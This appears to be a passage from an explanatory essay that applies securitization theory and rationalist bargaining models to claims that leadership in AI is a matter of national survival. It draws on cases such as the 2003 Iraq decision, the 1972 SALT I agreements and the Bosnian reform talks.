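# Securitization of AI: when leadership in AI is treated as a matter of survival and leaves ordinary bargaining

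## What securitization means

Securitization is the process by which someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts that description, and measures outside the usual rules become possible. The idea belongs to the study of international relations. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, trace it to a 1989 working paper by Ole Wæver, a researcher at a peace research institute in Copenhagen. Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed it into a full theory in *Security* (1998), and their approach is called the Copenhagen School. Researchers have since applied it to migration, terrorism, epidemics and climate change. Artificial intelligence is a newer case, because some politicians and company heads now describe leadership in it as a matter of national survival.

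The talk of survival mostly concerns very general and powerful AI systems. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence means a system that far surpasses the best human minds at almost everything. The policy tool that comes up most often is the export control, a government rule on what its companies may sell abroad and to whom. Advanced computer chips are the usual example. Securitization theorists try to answer questions such as whether a ban on selling chips to a rival is an emergency measure or ordinary trade policy.

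### Doing things with words

Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* begins by criticizing the reformers of the 1980s, who wanted to widen the meaning of security from mostly the military defense of the state to include poverty, pollution, migration and other problems. Wæver thought this left the important part of the word's meaning unchanged, because calling any problem a security issue still evokes threat and defense and gives the state a leading role. "This is not always an improvement," he wrote. He also rejected the assumptions, shared by reformers and traditionalists, that security is a fact that exists before anybody talks about it and that more of it is always better.

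Wæver treats security as a speech act rather than a fact that exists before anyone speaks of it. The idea of a speech act comes from the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences change the world while seeming only to describe it. A bride who says "I do", for example, enters a marriage by saying it. Baele and Thomson set out the three layers Austin found in such an utterance: the words themselves, what the speaker does in uttering them (warning, promising, betting), and the effects on those who hear. When a minister says that a foreign technology threatens the nation, the words look like a description. Wæver argues that in uttering them, the minister moves the matter into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means will block the threat. If the speech act succeeds, listeners feel frightened or convinced enough to let that happen.

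The Copenhagen theorists ask what calling something a security threat does, and set aside whether the threat is real, because the label so often fails to match the danger. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorists do. Governments accept road deaths as a given, but have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance, suspended civil rights and wars. Threats can still be real, and Wæver grants that a state needs the strength to resist a foreign army crossing its border. But true and false claims of mortal danger can give governments the same powers. Someone who believes that a superintelligence would be deadly may therefore still want to know what follows politically once a president says so.

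The method gives no help in deciding whether an emergency is warranted. According to Critical Legal Thinking, some critics of the school think the climate crisis is so dire that governments ought to securitize it. Wæver instead prefers desecuritization where circumstances allow, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment. He reasons that secure and insecure people both face a danger and differ only in whether they have an answer to it, while people who face no such danger do not talk about security at all.

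### The parts of a securitization

Securitization begins when a securitizing actor declares that something is under mortal threat. According to Baele and Thomson, the theory's founders held that these actors could range from political leaders and bureaucracies to lobbyists and pressure groups. Wæver, however, insists that only elites speak security, and only "in an institutional voice". The head of an AI company can warn that a rival nation is about to win, but only the state can act on that claim by classifying a laboratory's research or forbidding a sale abroad.

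Most of the harms governments deal with never become security problems. For Wæver, a security problem is one that could undercut the political order itself and so "alter the premises for all other questions". A country that loses its independence no longer has a say over its schools or pensions, so a threat to independence takes priority over everything else. Wæver takes this pattern from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Entering a war is a political decision, but once at war a state has to fight to win, and it will fight worse if it keeps playing politics. Securitization applies this pattern outside war. It fits most easily where there is an adversary with a will. Wæver notes that pollution is a harder fit, since nobody means it as an attack.

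The referent object is the thing whose survival the actor says is in danger. According to the 1998 book, as quoted by Critical Legal Thinking, it must have "a legitimate claim to survival". It is usually the state, but depending on the field it may also be a national economy, a religious community or an animal species. In 1995, Wæver had held that the concept of security refers to the state and that "global security" was an unclear idea. The later book allows a wider range of referent objects, and theorists now also study securitization on behalf of humanity as a whole, or macrosecuritization. The choice of referent object makes a large difference for AI, because a danger to one nation calls for a different response from a danger to all of them.

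A declaration alone is only a securitizing move. It also needs the support of an audience, the people whose acceptance the actor depends on, such as a legislature, officials, allies or the public. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, quote the founders' rule that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Securitizing moves often fail, and Wæver gives the example of Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades the communist regimes had been able to block unwanted change by declaring it a threat to the system. Wæver argues that this stopped working because the regimes lost support within their own ruling elites, and nobody in the inner circle wanted to make the declaration.

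A successful securitizing move gives the actor permission for exceptional measures, such as force, special powers, secrecy, bans, and the suspension of rights that people would otherwise insist on. Wæver observes that an actor who invokes security also raises the stakes and risks a general loss of authority if the move fails. This gives even a cynical politician some reason to use the word sparingly, though it is hard to say how strong a reason.

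### From bargaining to emergency, and the place of risk

The founders placed every public issue on a scale from non-political to politicized to securitized. The state leaves a non-political issue alone. A politicized issue is "part of public policy, requiring government decision and resource allocations", as Critical Legal Thinking quotes them. A securitized issue has gone beyond the established rules. They define desecuritization as the return of an issue to "the normal bargaining process of the political sphere", which is their name for the middle condition. In that condition, according to Hansen (2012) in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, people claim that the issue matters to the whole society and open it to debate. Ordinary bargaining allows a party to give way on one thing to get another, or to lose this year and come back next year, but a party that believes its survival is at stake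 will see much less to trade.

The founders of securitization theory were inconsistent about how sharply securitization differs from politicization, since they also called it "a more extreme version of politicization", a phrase that Hansen picks out. The political scientists Goddard and Krebs think that the line is much too sharp. They point out that if security really overrode everything else, states would spend money on nothing else. Yet legislators haggle over defense budgets, and voters resent the taxes, even when nobody doubts that more arms would mean more safety. People engage in politics over security policy as well as over what gets called a security issue. This seems right, and it means that the difference between politicization and securitization is better treated as a matter of degree.

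It also leaves out cases in which a government treats an issue as dangerous without naming an enemy or declaring an emergency. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argues that this is a separate kind of speech act with its own grammar. He defines threats as direct causes of harm, such as an army, and risks as the conditions that make harm possible. Governments defend against threats and try to defeat them, but they govern risks through long-term precaution, without expecting to eliminate them. The grammar of risk appears in a rule that developers must test a new AI model for dangerous abilities before they release it, and the grammar of threat in a call to build the model before the enemy does.

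Scholars disagree about whether risk framing is a rival to securitization or a mild form of it. Corry treats the two as distinct. Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, distinguish "threat-oriented" from "risk-oriented" securitization and looked for both in how Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for climate change. They found some risk-oriented securitization that appeared as business as usual. Corry's distinction is more useful for questions about bargaining. If officials work as they normally do and break no rules, the issue has not left ordinary politics, and calling the result securitization obscures that. Barquet, Englund and Rhinard (2024), in *Climate adaptation in multi-level governance systems*, likewise treat security, risk and normal politics as three possible responses.

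Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, tell threat from risk in practice by looking at the language, the tools, and whose expertise or authority counts. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023) gives word lists and examples under similar headings. The table's risk and threat columns draw on both sources. The column on ordinary bargaining extends the founders' description, and the last row is an inference from all three grammars.

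| | Ordinary bargaining | Risk framing | Securitization |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker claims | The issue matters and calls for a public decision | Harm is possible and its sources need steady management | Survival is at stake and there is no time |
| Typical words | Cost, benefit, fairness, interest | Probability, resilience, precaution, uncertainty | Existential, urgent, emergency, defense |
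| Who takes the lead | Legislators, ministries, interest groups | Scientists, risk managers, insurers | Military, police, central command |
| Usual tools | Laws, budgets, negotiated trade-offs | Risk models, assessments, guidelines | Military preparedness, surveillance, emergency powers |
| Room for compromise | Wide | Wide, and largely about how much precaution to pay for | Narrow, by the speaker's own account |

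A single country's policy can frame different problems in different ways. The Dutch study, which rests on 19 policy documents and seven interviews, found signs of risk framing in the country's plans for flooding but none in its plans for heat and drought. AI policy is likely to be mixed too, and chips, model testing and faked videos may each be framed differently. Framings also spread between institutions. Morsut and Rhinard found that the United Nations first treated climate change as a risk and influenced the European Union's adaptation policy, and that the EU occasionally brought the language of threat back into the UN.

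Vocabulary alone is also a poor guide to whether an issue has been securitized. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, a 2012 study of global climate politics, finds that apocalyptic images of climate change rarely led to exceptional measures and mostly advanced risk management instead.

### Blair and Iraq, 2003

The British decision to join the invasion of Iraq illustrates the parts of securitization and a difficulty in applying them. Tony Blair, the prime minister, was the securitizing actor. The threat was Saddam Hussein's supposed weapons of mass destruction, the referent object was the safety of Britain and its allies, and the exceptional measure was a war. The audience is harder to identify.

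Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, identifies at least two audiences for Blair's case on Iraq. The public could give "moral" support by agreeing that Iraq was a security matter, and Parliament could give "formal" support by agreeing to the extraordinary means. Roe therefore divides securitization into a stage of identification and a stage of mobilization, and judges Parliament's formal support the more crucial. As Balzacq and colleagues summarize the case, Blair lacked the moral support of public opinion but secured Parliament's agreement, and the invasion went ahead.

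In the United States, by contrast, George W. Bush did convince a majority of the public that Saddam Hussein had such weapons ready for use, according to the same paper. Both countries invaded, even though the other country's public withheld its support. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that the war did not depend on public belief. It did not depend on the claim being true either, since inspectors found no stockpiles afterwards.

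Even the parliamentary vote is less clear evidence than it looks. A member of Parliament can vote for a war out of party loyalty or concern for the alliance with Washington, without finding the intelligence about weapons very convincing. Formal consent is easy to observe, but it is harder to know what the people who gave it had accepted.

### How would anyone know that the audience has accepted?

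This difficulty is the main objection to the theory. The founders made securitization depend on the audience's acceptance but never said how to recognize it. The closest they came to a criterion was that the claim must resonate enough to make it possible to justify emergency measures. Balzacq and colleagues find this vague. Three critics they cite all use the word "radically" to describe how little the founders had worked out here, and Wæver has conceded that the audience needs "a better definition". One proposed repair is to treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, so somebody still has to decide how much change is enough. The repair also makes the argument circular, because if the new policy is the proof that the audience accepted the claim, the acceptance can no longer explain the new policy.

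Goddard and Krebs make a related point with an example that bears directly on AI. Neoconservatives and one school of realist scholars in the United States had long insisted that conflict with China was inevitable. For some 25 years few people listened, and Americans talked of China more as an opportunity than as a threat. Then that balance shifted and the warnings began to catch on. The warnings had been vigorous all along, so a theory based only on speeches cannot explain the change.

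The sociological version of the theory, whose best-known author is Thierry Balzacq, treats securitization as a process with a history and a setting, in which speaker and audience influence each other. Its analysts look at context (what the audience already feared), power relations (who could punish a refusal), and practices and policy tools. Baele and Thomson mention border fences, the linking of security databases with ordinary ones, and the creation of specialist institutions. Such measures can turn migration into a security matter without a major speech, because officials begin to treat migrants as suspects and the public draws conclusions from that treatment. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, had criticized the original framework as too narrow in these respects, because it considered only the speech of dominant actors and only the moment of intervention.

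Sociological writers note that there are usually several audiences, and that some matter more than others. The most important is the one that can authorize the actor to act, which Balzacq and colleagues call the "enabling audience". In Britain in 2003 that was Parliament. For an order that a president can sign alone, it may be a handful of officials and lawyers, and public opinion will count only later, if at all.

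The sociological version is more realistic because it includes metaphors, images, emotions, routines and equipment, but with so much included it can become hard to say what would not count as securitization. Vuori defends the speech-act version partly because it keeps in view the responsibility of those who declare something a security issue, and thinks it can take context seriously without becoming a map of social causes. Rita Floyd goes further than either camp and rejects the requirements that an audience give its approval and that the threat be existential. If she is right, the founders' test is too demanding and securitization is more common than they would have recognized. For a study of bargaining, the demanding test still seems the better starting point, because the usual trade-offs may well have continued in cases that meet only a looser test.

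### Three checks

No version of the theory provides a way to measure acceptance, but the dispute narrows down what to look for. An observer can ask three questions about any AI policy.

1. Did someone with authority claim that survival was at stake? Talk of competition, leadership or even a race falls short of this. The speaker has to name something that might not survive, and present its loss as one that no later success could make good.

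2. Did the audience that matters accept the claim? That audience is the one able to grant or refuse the measure in question: a legislature for a statute, allied governments for a joint embargo, senior officials for a secret program. Polls are evidence about a different audience. A vote is good evidence of consent and weaker evidence of belief, so it helps to know what else the voters stood to gain.

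3. Did the rules change? Here the comparison is between how officials handled the issue before the claim and how they handled it afterwards. Export controls are a hard case, because governments already had procedures for them and can use them as routine trade policy. A chip restriction that companies can contest, and that diplomats can offer to relax in return for something, remains within ordinary bargaining however grim the speech that announced it. If officials put the same restriction beyond challenge and refuse to discuss it at any price, it has left.

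## When a claim of survival blocks a deal, and when it does not

People bargain over their survival fairly often. Besieged towns surrender on terms, and armies trying to destroy each other agree to ceasefires. An issue can therefore be a matter of survival and still be negotiable, though politicians who call something a matter of survival often go on to call it non-negotiable. Securitization theorists partly agree with these politicians, since on their account a successful claim of this kind takes an issue out of ordinary bargaining. But whether a deal is possible depends on things the claim leaves open, above all what each side expects to happen without a deal and whether it can trust the other side to keep one.

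### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states keep fighting wars even though wars are costly. Both sides know beforehand that fighting will destroy things they value, and whatever settlement the war leads to, both would be better off agreeing to it without fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to include both each side's reasons for fighting and what kept them from finding a bargain they both preferred.

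In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize. If they go to war, state 1 wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. War costs the states c1 and c2 respectively, measured relative to the value of the prize. State 1 can expect p − c1 from fighting and will refuse any smaller share. State 2 can expect 1 − p − c2, so it will let state 1 have up to p + c2. Both states prefer any share between p − c1 and p + c2 to war. This bargaining range is c1 + c2 wide, so there is room for a deal whenever fighting costs anything.

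The result assumes that the states can divide the prize as finely as they like, that neither is risk-seeking, and that both know there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Fearon thinks these assumptions are not very demanding. He complains that scholars of war widely assume rational states can reach a deadlock in which there is no agreement that both prefer to fighting, when such a deadlock is much harder to produce than it looks.

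The same reasoning can apply to AI if the alternative to a deal is an unrestrained race between two states instead of a war. This illustration uses invented numbers and makes the large assumption that a single winner takes the whole prize. Suppose that the prize is worth 100, that each state has an even chance of winning, and that each loses 10 by racing, through spending, accidents and neglected safety work. Each state can then expect 40 from racing, which is half of 100, less 10. Each will accept any deal that gives it at least 40, so both will accept any division that gives state 1 between 40 and 60. A share might consist of computing power, markets, or a say over the rules for the most capable systems.

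### What a bigger stake changes

If the leaders of both states sincerely declare that AI is a matter of survival, one way to represent this is to raise the prize to 1,000 while racing still costs each state 10. Each state can now expect 490 from the race, and the acceptable shares run from 490 to 510. This range is as wide as before in absolute terms, but it has shrunk from 20% of the prize to 2%. In Fearon's notation, c1 and c2 have each fallen from 0.1 to 0.01. A claim of survival makes the costs of conflict small relative to the prize, but it does not reduce them to zero.

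Many people who worry about losing a race in AI also worry about the race itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that racing destroys the whole prize for both sides, because someone rushes and builds a system that nobody can control. Each state now expects nine tenths of 500, less 10, which is 440. The range widens to between 440 and 560, or 12% of the stake. A larger stake increases the loss from ruin as well as the gain from victory, so the range stays above 10% of the stake however large the stake becomes. A higher stake therefore shrinks the range, as a share of the stake, only if the costs of racing do not grow in proportion.

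This depends on both states believing in the danger. If only state 1 does, it will accept 440, but its rival still expects 490 from the race and will concede no more than 510. This widens the range of possible deals, but every added deal gives the worried state less than 490. That state therefore has a reason to hide how worried it is.

A claim of survival may also imply an aversion to risk, which treating survival as a large number misses. Fearon notes that states which dislike risk have more room for agreement, and have some room even when fighting is free. Suppose each state values a share by its square root, so that each additional gain matters less. A certain 250 is then as good as an even chance of 1,000 or nothing, and the range of acceptable deals runs from 250 to 750 before counting the costs of racing. A government that really believes total defeat would end the country ought to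 find a guaranteed share very attractive.

Other leaders who speak of survival mean that anything short of victory would be fatal. A guaranteed half of the prize is worth little to them, since they expect to perish with it. Whether a claim of survival blocks a deal therefore depends heavily on how large a share the speaker thinks is needed to survive. If a share near zero is enough, concern for survival is a reason to compromise. If both sides think they need more than half, no division of the prize can satisfy them both.

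### How the range closes

When the range of deals that both sides prefer to a contest is narrow, slight overconfidence can eliminate it. Fearon gives the example of two players who can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. With even odds, each expects $30 from the fight, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each demands at least $80, and no split satisfies both. In the AI illustration, with a stake of 1,000 and no risk of ruin, much less confidence rules out a deal. If both governments put their own chances at 52%, each expects 510 from the race, so together they demand at least 1,020.

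| | Each side's expected value from racing | Shares for state 1 that both accept | Width, as part of the stake | Range closes if both rate their own chances above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of 100 | 40 | 40 to 60 | 20% | 60% |
| Stake of 1,000 | 490 | 490 to 510 | 2% | 51% |
| Stake of 1,000, with a 10% chance of ruin | 440 | 440 to 560 | 12% | about 57% |

Rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon traces such disagreements to private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and neither can simply believe what the other says, because each gains from exaggerating. Securitization plausibly makes this worse, because secrecy is one of the usual exceptional measures, and a government that classifies its laboratories' progress leaves its rival to guess. Talks could therefore fail even if both governments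 were willing to hold them.

Domestic politics can close the bargaining range more completely. Suppose that the leaders on both sides would lose office if they accepted less than 600. Together they need 1,200, but there is only 1,000 to divide. Even one such leader is enough to block a deal, because the rival would get at most 400, and even the dangerous race is worth 440 to it. The deal fails although the technology and the costs of racing haven't changed. This goes beyond Fearon's formal model, which treats each state as a single actor, but he suspects that domestic politics is the usual reason states fail to create a compromise that was available in principle.

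Leaders talk as though they had such minimums. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, recall that the Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak reportedly backed away from returning the Golan Heights to Syria in 1999, saying "My people won't understand." Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, reportedly said at Camp David that he had no mandate to compromise over East Jerusalem. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such statements are true, because a negotiator may get better terms by claiming that a compromise would anger the public at home.

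Cavatorta and colleagues also tested what the two publics would accept. In the spring of 2022 they asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank possible peace deals against the status quo. The deals combined eight issues, including settlements, holy sites and water, in 256 ways. From the rankings they estimated that both publics, on average, preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo. A bargaining range therefore existed in a conflict that both sides describe as existential, yet there was no deal. However, a deal that each public prefers on average could still be opposed by a minority large and angry enough to bring down a government, and the survey predates the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza.

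### When nobody can split the prize

An indivisible issue is one that the parties cannot or will not split or trade against something else. If leadership in AI were indivisible, with one state in charge and the other subordinate, the comfortable range between 440 and 560 would seem useless, because each state could get only everything or nothing.

Fearon accepts that indivisibility could in principle explain a war, but doubts that it often does. Most disputes have several dimensions, and states can bring in other issues or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Even when only two outcomes are possible, the parties can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince would get the Spanish throne. The candidates could have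 alternated year by year, but presumably nobody suggested this, and it would have broken so many conventions that no government could have carried it out at home.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate explanation for war. A war over something that cannot be split is a kind of lottery, in which state 1 wins with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize. State 1 expects p(1 − d) from the war and state 2 expects (1 − p)(1 − d). If they instead held an actual lottery with the same odds, they would expect p and 1 − p, which is more for both because nothing is destroyed. Both states therefore always do better under some agreement than in a costly fight, even over an indivisible prize. In the AI illustration, a lottery at even odds is worth 500 to each state, while the dangerous race is worth 440. Alternatively,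 one state could take everything and pay the other something between 440 and 560.

A draw settles the matter only if the loser accepts the result. Powell compares this with two companies that prefer arbitration to court. Arbitration saves them both money, but only if it is binding, because otherwise the loser will go to court anyway. States have no court above them to make a result binding. A state that lost a draw over AI would still have its chips and engineers, and could quietly start again. A state that had promised payments in return for the lead might see no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides now but neither can trust the other to keep it.

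Commitment problems can prevent agreement over divisible things too, especially when power is shifting. A state that is weak today but expects to be strong soon has to promise its stronger rival a good share of everything in the future to avoid a fight now. Once strong, it will want to renegotiate, and the rival, expecting this, may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. In Powell's model, if both states care enough about the future, the stronger one will fight when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, where Δ is the rise in the weaker state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, a shift of a little over 11 percentage points is enough. A state that leads in AI and expects a rival to overtake it during an agreed pause would face the same temptation.

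Britain's position in 1939 is Powell's example of a government that learned more about its opponent and became less willing to deal. In the 1930s, while Hitler's aims were uncertain, Britain and France offered him one concession after another. His aims became clearer after he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and a few days before the war the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating him. British leaders had good reason by then to think that their survival was at stake, but they had become unwilling to deal because they no longer expected Hitler to stop once he was given territory. Only a year earlier, at Munich, they had been willing to trade territory for peace.

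States must also spend money to maintain an agreement. Powell points out that many models of war leave out what states spend on the forces that deter an attack, and a state may fight rather than pay for deterrence indefinitely. For an AI agreement, the equivalent expense would be inspections and monitoring. With a stake of 1,000 and no risk of ruin, a deal that cost each state more than 10 to police would be worse than racing. With the 10% risk of ruin, each could spend up to 60 before the deal became worse than racing.

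### How an issue comes to look indivisible

Powell's argument is logically sound, but it doesn't explain why nobody proposes the lottery. Goddard (2009), in *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)*, finds an answer in what politicians say to their own supporters. They justify a claim to territory in terms that will win allies at home and discredit their opponents. Those justifications appeal to some groups and repel others, and over time they can leave the politicians who use them unable to recognize any claim by the other side as legitimate. When the two sides then meet, their claims are incompatible. On this account, the struggle for support makes the territory indivisible, though the politicians may never have intended it.

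In Ulster that struggle was over whether Ireland should govern itself. Goddard describes nearly a century of conflict that followed, with more than 3,600 deaths, and then growing confidence from 1998 onwards that the peace would last. Old hatreds and geography do not easily explain why Ulster had been indivisible, because it became divisible again although the land had not changed. Jerusalem has so far not become divisible again, which is a reason not to expect such changes to happen by themselves.

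Claims of survival are also aimed at an audience at home. A leader who has told voters that second place in AI means ruin will find it awkward to return from a summit with an equal share, even if the leader made the claim only to get a budget through the legislature. The minimum of 600 in the illustration could arise this way, without anyone having calculated it.

Some issues also resist compromise because they involve sacred values. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that its members refuse to weigh it against ordinary goods. The paper calls exchanging a sacred value for money or convenience a taboo trade-off, and setting one sacred value against another a tragic trade-off.

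In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. Participants rated their outrage at him from 1 to 7. In the taboo version, their average rating was about 1.5 when he quickly chose to save the boy, but 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought. In the tragic version, participants judged him more favorably when he thought for a long time. So people can condemn someone for considering a taboo trade-off even when he rejects it, which is discouraging for diplomats who want to find out informally what the other side might concede.

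Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested the idea with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises they were asked about, but only some held a sacred value, meaning they believed that no benefit to their people could ever justify giving way. The researchers presented each participant with a hypothetical peace deal. Some deals added a material benefit, such as $1 billion a year for a hundred years, and others added a symbolic concession in which the opponent gave up something it held sacred. The material benefit reduced opposition among participants who had strong preferences but not sacred values. Among those with sacred values, it increased anger and support for violence, even when the benefit was a life without war. The symbolic concession reduced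 their anger, though it did not make them think the deal was more likely to work.

People may say "this is not for sale" because they fear for their security, because the good can't be divided, or because they hold it sacred, and a negotiator would have to treat each case differently. Someone who makes a security claim is predicting what will happen if the other side gets its way, and may relent if there is another way to stay safe. When a good can't be divided, the problem is practical, and the parties can look for a way to draw lots, take turns or compensate whoever goes without. People who hold something sacred object to weighing it against other things at all, so a larger payment may only insult them more.

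People can also come to treat a technology as sacred. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Iranians for *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010) and found a small but politically significant group for whom offers of money and threats of sanctions increased disapproval of a deal. This group reacted that way to deals over nuclear energy but not over nuclear weapons, although weapons have the more obvious connection with national survival. The result suggests that treating something as vital to security is different from treating it as sacred, and that a technology can become sacred within a few years. It would be worth knowing whether any public treats leadership in AI as sacred.

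Sacred values are less rigid than the people who hold them claim. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Arms control is easy to redescribe this way. A leader who gives up a weapon for money looks corrupt, but one who gives it up so that the enemy will give up a similar weapon is weighing one danger to the nation against another, and can take credit for deliberating at length.

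### Missiles in 1972

A claim of survival does not by itself rule out bargaining. Nuclear weapons were a matter of survival for both the United States and the Soviet Union. Each could destroy the other within hours, both governments had said so for years, and their audiences had accepted secrecy and enormous military budgets as a result. Yet in May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms control agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement from the same Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years.

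The thaw between the two countries known as détente helped. The issue had already partly left emergency treatment by the time they signed, because diplomats had been haggling over missile numbers since 1969. But each government still regarded the other's missiles as a mortal danger, and that was why they negotiated. An unlimited race offered neither of them much hope of a usable victory and exposed both to ruin, so the bargaining range, in the terms of the illustration, was wide.

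The terms also kept the commitment problem small. Each country could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the counting. Both kept more than enough weapons to retaliate, so cheating would have brought only a limited advantage and the victim would have had time to respond. The ABM Treaty also allowed for emergencies. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests", as the United States did in 2002.

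The stakes were quite divisible. The Soviet Union kept more launchers, while the United States had more bombers and a lead in fitting several warheads to one missile, and the interim agreement restricted neither. Both countries later added thousands of warheads, so the deal covered much less than the whole danger. The unequal launcher numbers caused trouble in Washington. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, but when Congress approved the interim agreement, it added Senator Henry Jackson's demand that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The domestic audience had set a minimum for the next negotiation without blocking the current deal.

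SALT I is weaker evidence about a race that one side expects to win. If leaders believe that the first to build some AI system will be safe from retaliation, they will see a narrower range of acceptable deals than Nixon and Brezhnev did, and will worry more about a rival cheating.

### Talks in Bosnia

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, talk of survival accompanied failed negotiations. The Dayton agreement of 1995 ended a three-year war and divided the country into two largely self-governing halves: Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs, and a federation of mostly Bosniaks and Croats. Both can veto national policies. In November 2008 the leaders of the three largest parties, including Milorad Dodik, the prime minister of Republika Srpska, met in the village of Prud and announced an outline agreement that included constitutional reform. Their talks collapsed in July 2009. That October the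 United States and the European Union tried again at a NATO base in Butmir, near Sarajevo, promising faster progress towards EU and NATO membership. Six of the seven parties rejected the proposal.

*‘A Blitzkrieg Against the Republika Srpska’* (2023) examines how politicians in Republika Srpska described these talks in 1,267 news articles. The opposition parties, which had been left out of the Prud talks, were the first to speak of survival, and they used the claim against Dodik. One party claimed that any vote for his party was a vote to abolish Republika Srpska. By the time of the Butmir talks, Dodik himself was the most vocal in making such claims, and warned that accepting the proposal would put the survival of Serbs in the region at risk. In November 2010, his party and its largest rival signed a pact to accept neither the Prud nor the Butmir process in future talks. Dodik declared at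 the signing that Republika Srpska was indivisible. No similarly ambitious attempt at reform had followed by the time the study appeared.

This looks very much like the leader who cannot accept less than 600. Dodik's opponents made any concession look like treason, he took a harder line than they did, and the pact then tied both parties to the result. Offering quicker EU and NATO membership as a side payment did not help.

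There are good reasons to doubt that securitization explains the whole failure. The parties that rejected the Butmir proposal included Croat and Bosniak ones, which were not defending Republika Srpska. Many observers think that political leaders on all sides profit from the existing constitution because it gives them jobs and contracts to hand out, and other scholars blame the mediators' tactics. The study also acknowledges that newspaper articles cannot show how the public received the warnings. Most importantly, the leaders lost very little when the talks failed. Two states in an arms race spend money on it every year until they reach a deal, but Dodik kept everything he already had without one. The bargaining range may therefore have been empty even before anyone mentioned survival.

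In an earlier case, from 2005 to 2007, Bosnia negotiated a Stabilization and Association Agreement with the EU, an early step towards membership. Kočan (2022), in *How Can “Overall Progress and Development” Fail in Post-Conflict Societies?*, finds that politicians in Republika Srpska also used these negotiations to portray outsiders and other Bosnians as a threat to its existence. The EU and Bosnia still signed the agreement in June 2008. The EU had insisted on putting the country's police under central control, which leaders in Republika Srpska resisted. In April 2008 the Bosnian parliament passed a much weaker reform that left the existing police forces in place, and the EU accepted it.

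Kočan concludes that the securitizing acts failed in terms of the outcome, since the signing went ahead. *'A Blitzkrieg Against the Republika Srpska'* treats the securitizing acts of 2009 as a success, partly because reform stopped. Judging securitization by whether the deal went through is circular, so it is safer to compare the acts themselves and the terms on offer. Similar warnings about the survival of Republika Srpska, some from the same politicians, came before a signature in one case and a refusal in the other. The terms differed more, as the EU gave up most of what it had asked for on the police, while the Butmir proposal would have strengthened the central government when leaders in Republika Srpska were determined to give it nothing more.

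The warnings did not stop the agreement, but Kočan finds that they became a lasting part of Bosnian politics and strengthened the position of Dodik's party. When Dodik went to Prud, five months after the EU agreement, his opponents could use the same story against him.

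## The claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world

Dodik could name Republika Srpska as the thing that might cease to exist. People who connect leadership in AI with world power are often much vaguer about what would be lost and who would lose it. Since 2017 presidents, officials and company heads have made some version of the claim. They spoke to different audiences and asked for different things, and most did not claim that anyone's survival was at stake, but commentators tend to quote them together as if they had all meant the same thing.

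### A school lesson and a development plan

The best-known version of this claim comes from President Vladimir Putin, who made it in a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl on September 1, 2017, the first day of the Russian school year. The Kremlin expected more than a million children to watch. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quotes the translation by the state-funded outlet RT: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the ..."

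People who quote the sentence usually leave out the rest of Putin's remarks. He also told the students that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, and that if Russia led, it would share its know-how with the whole world as it shares its nuclear technology. GantNews reports both remarks in slightly different words, so they don't depend on one translator's choices. The nuclear comparison makes the offer less generous than it sounds, since Russia builds reactors abroad for money and keeps its bomb designs secret. But offering to sell technology is very different from threatening conquest, and three days later Meyer was already complaining about outlets that had reported a Russian plan to take over the world.

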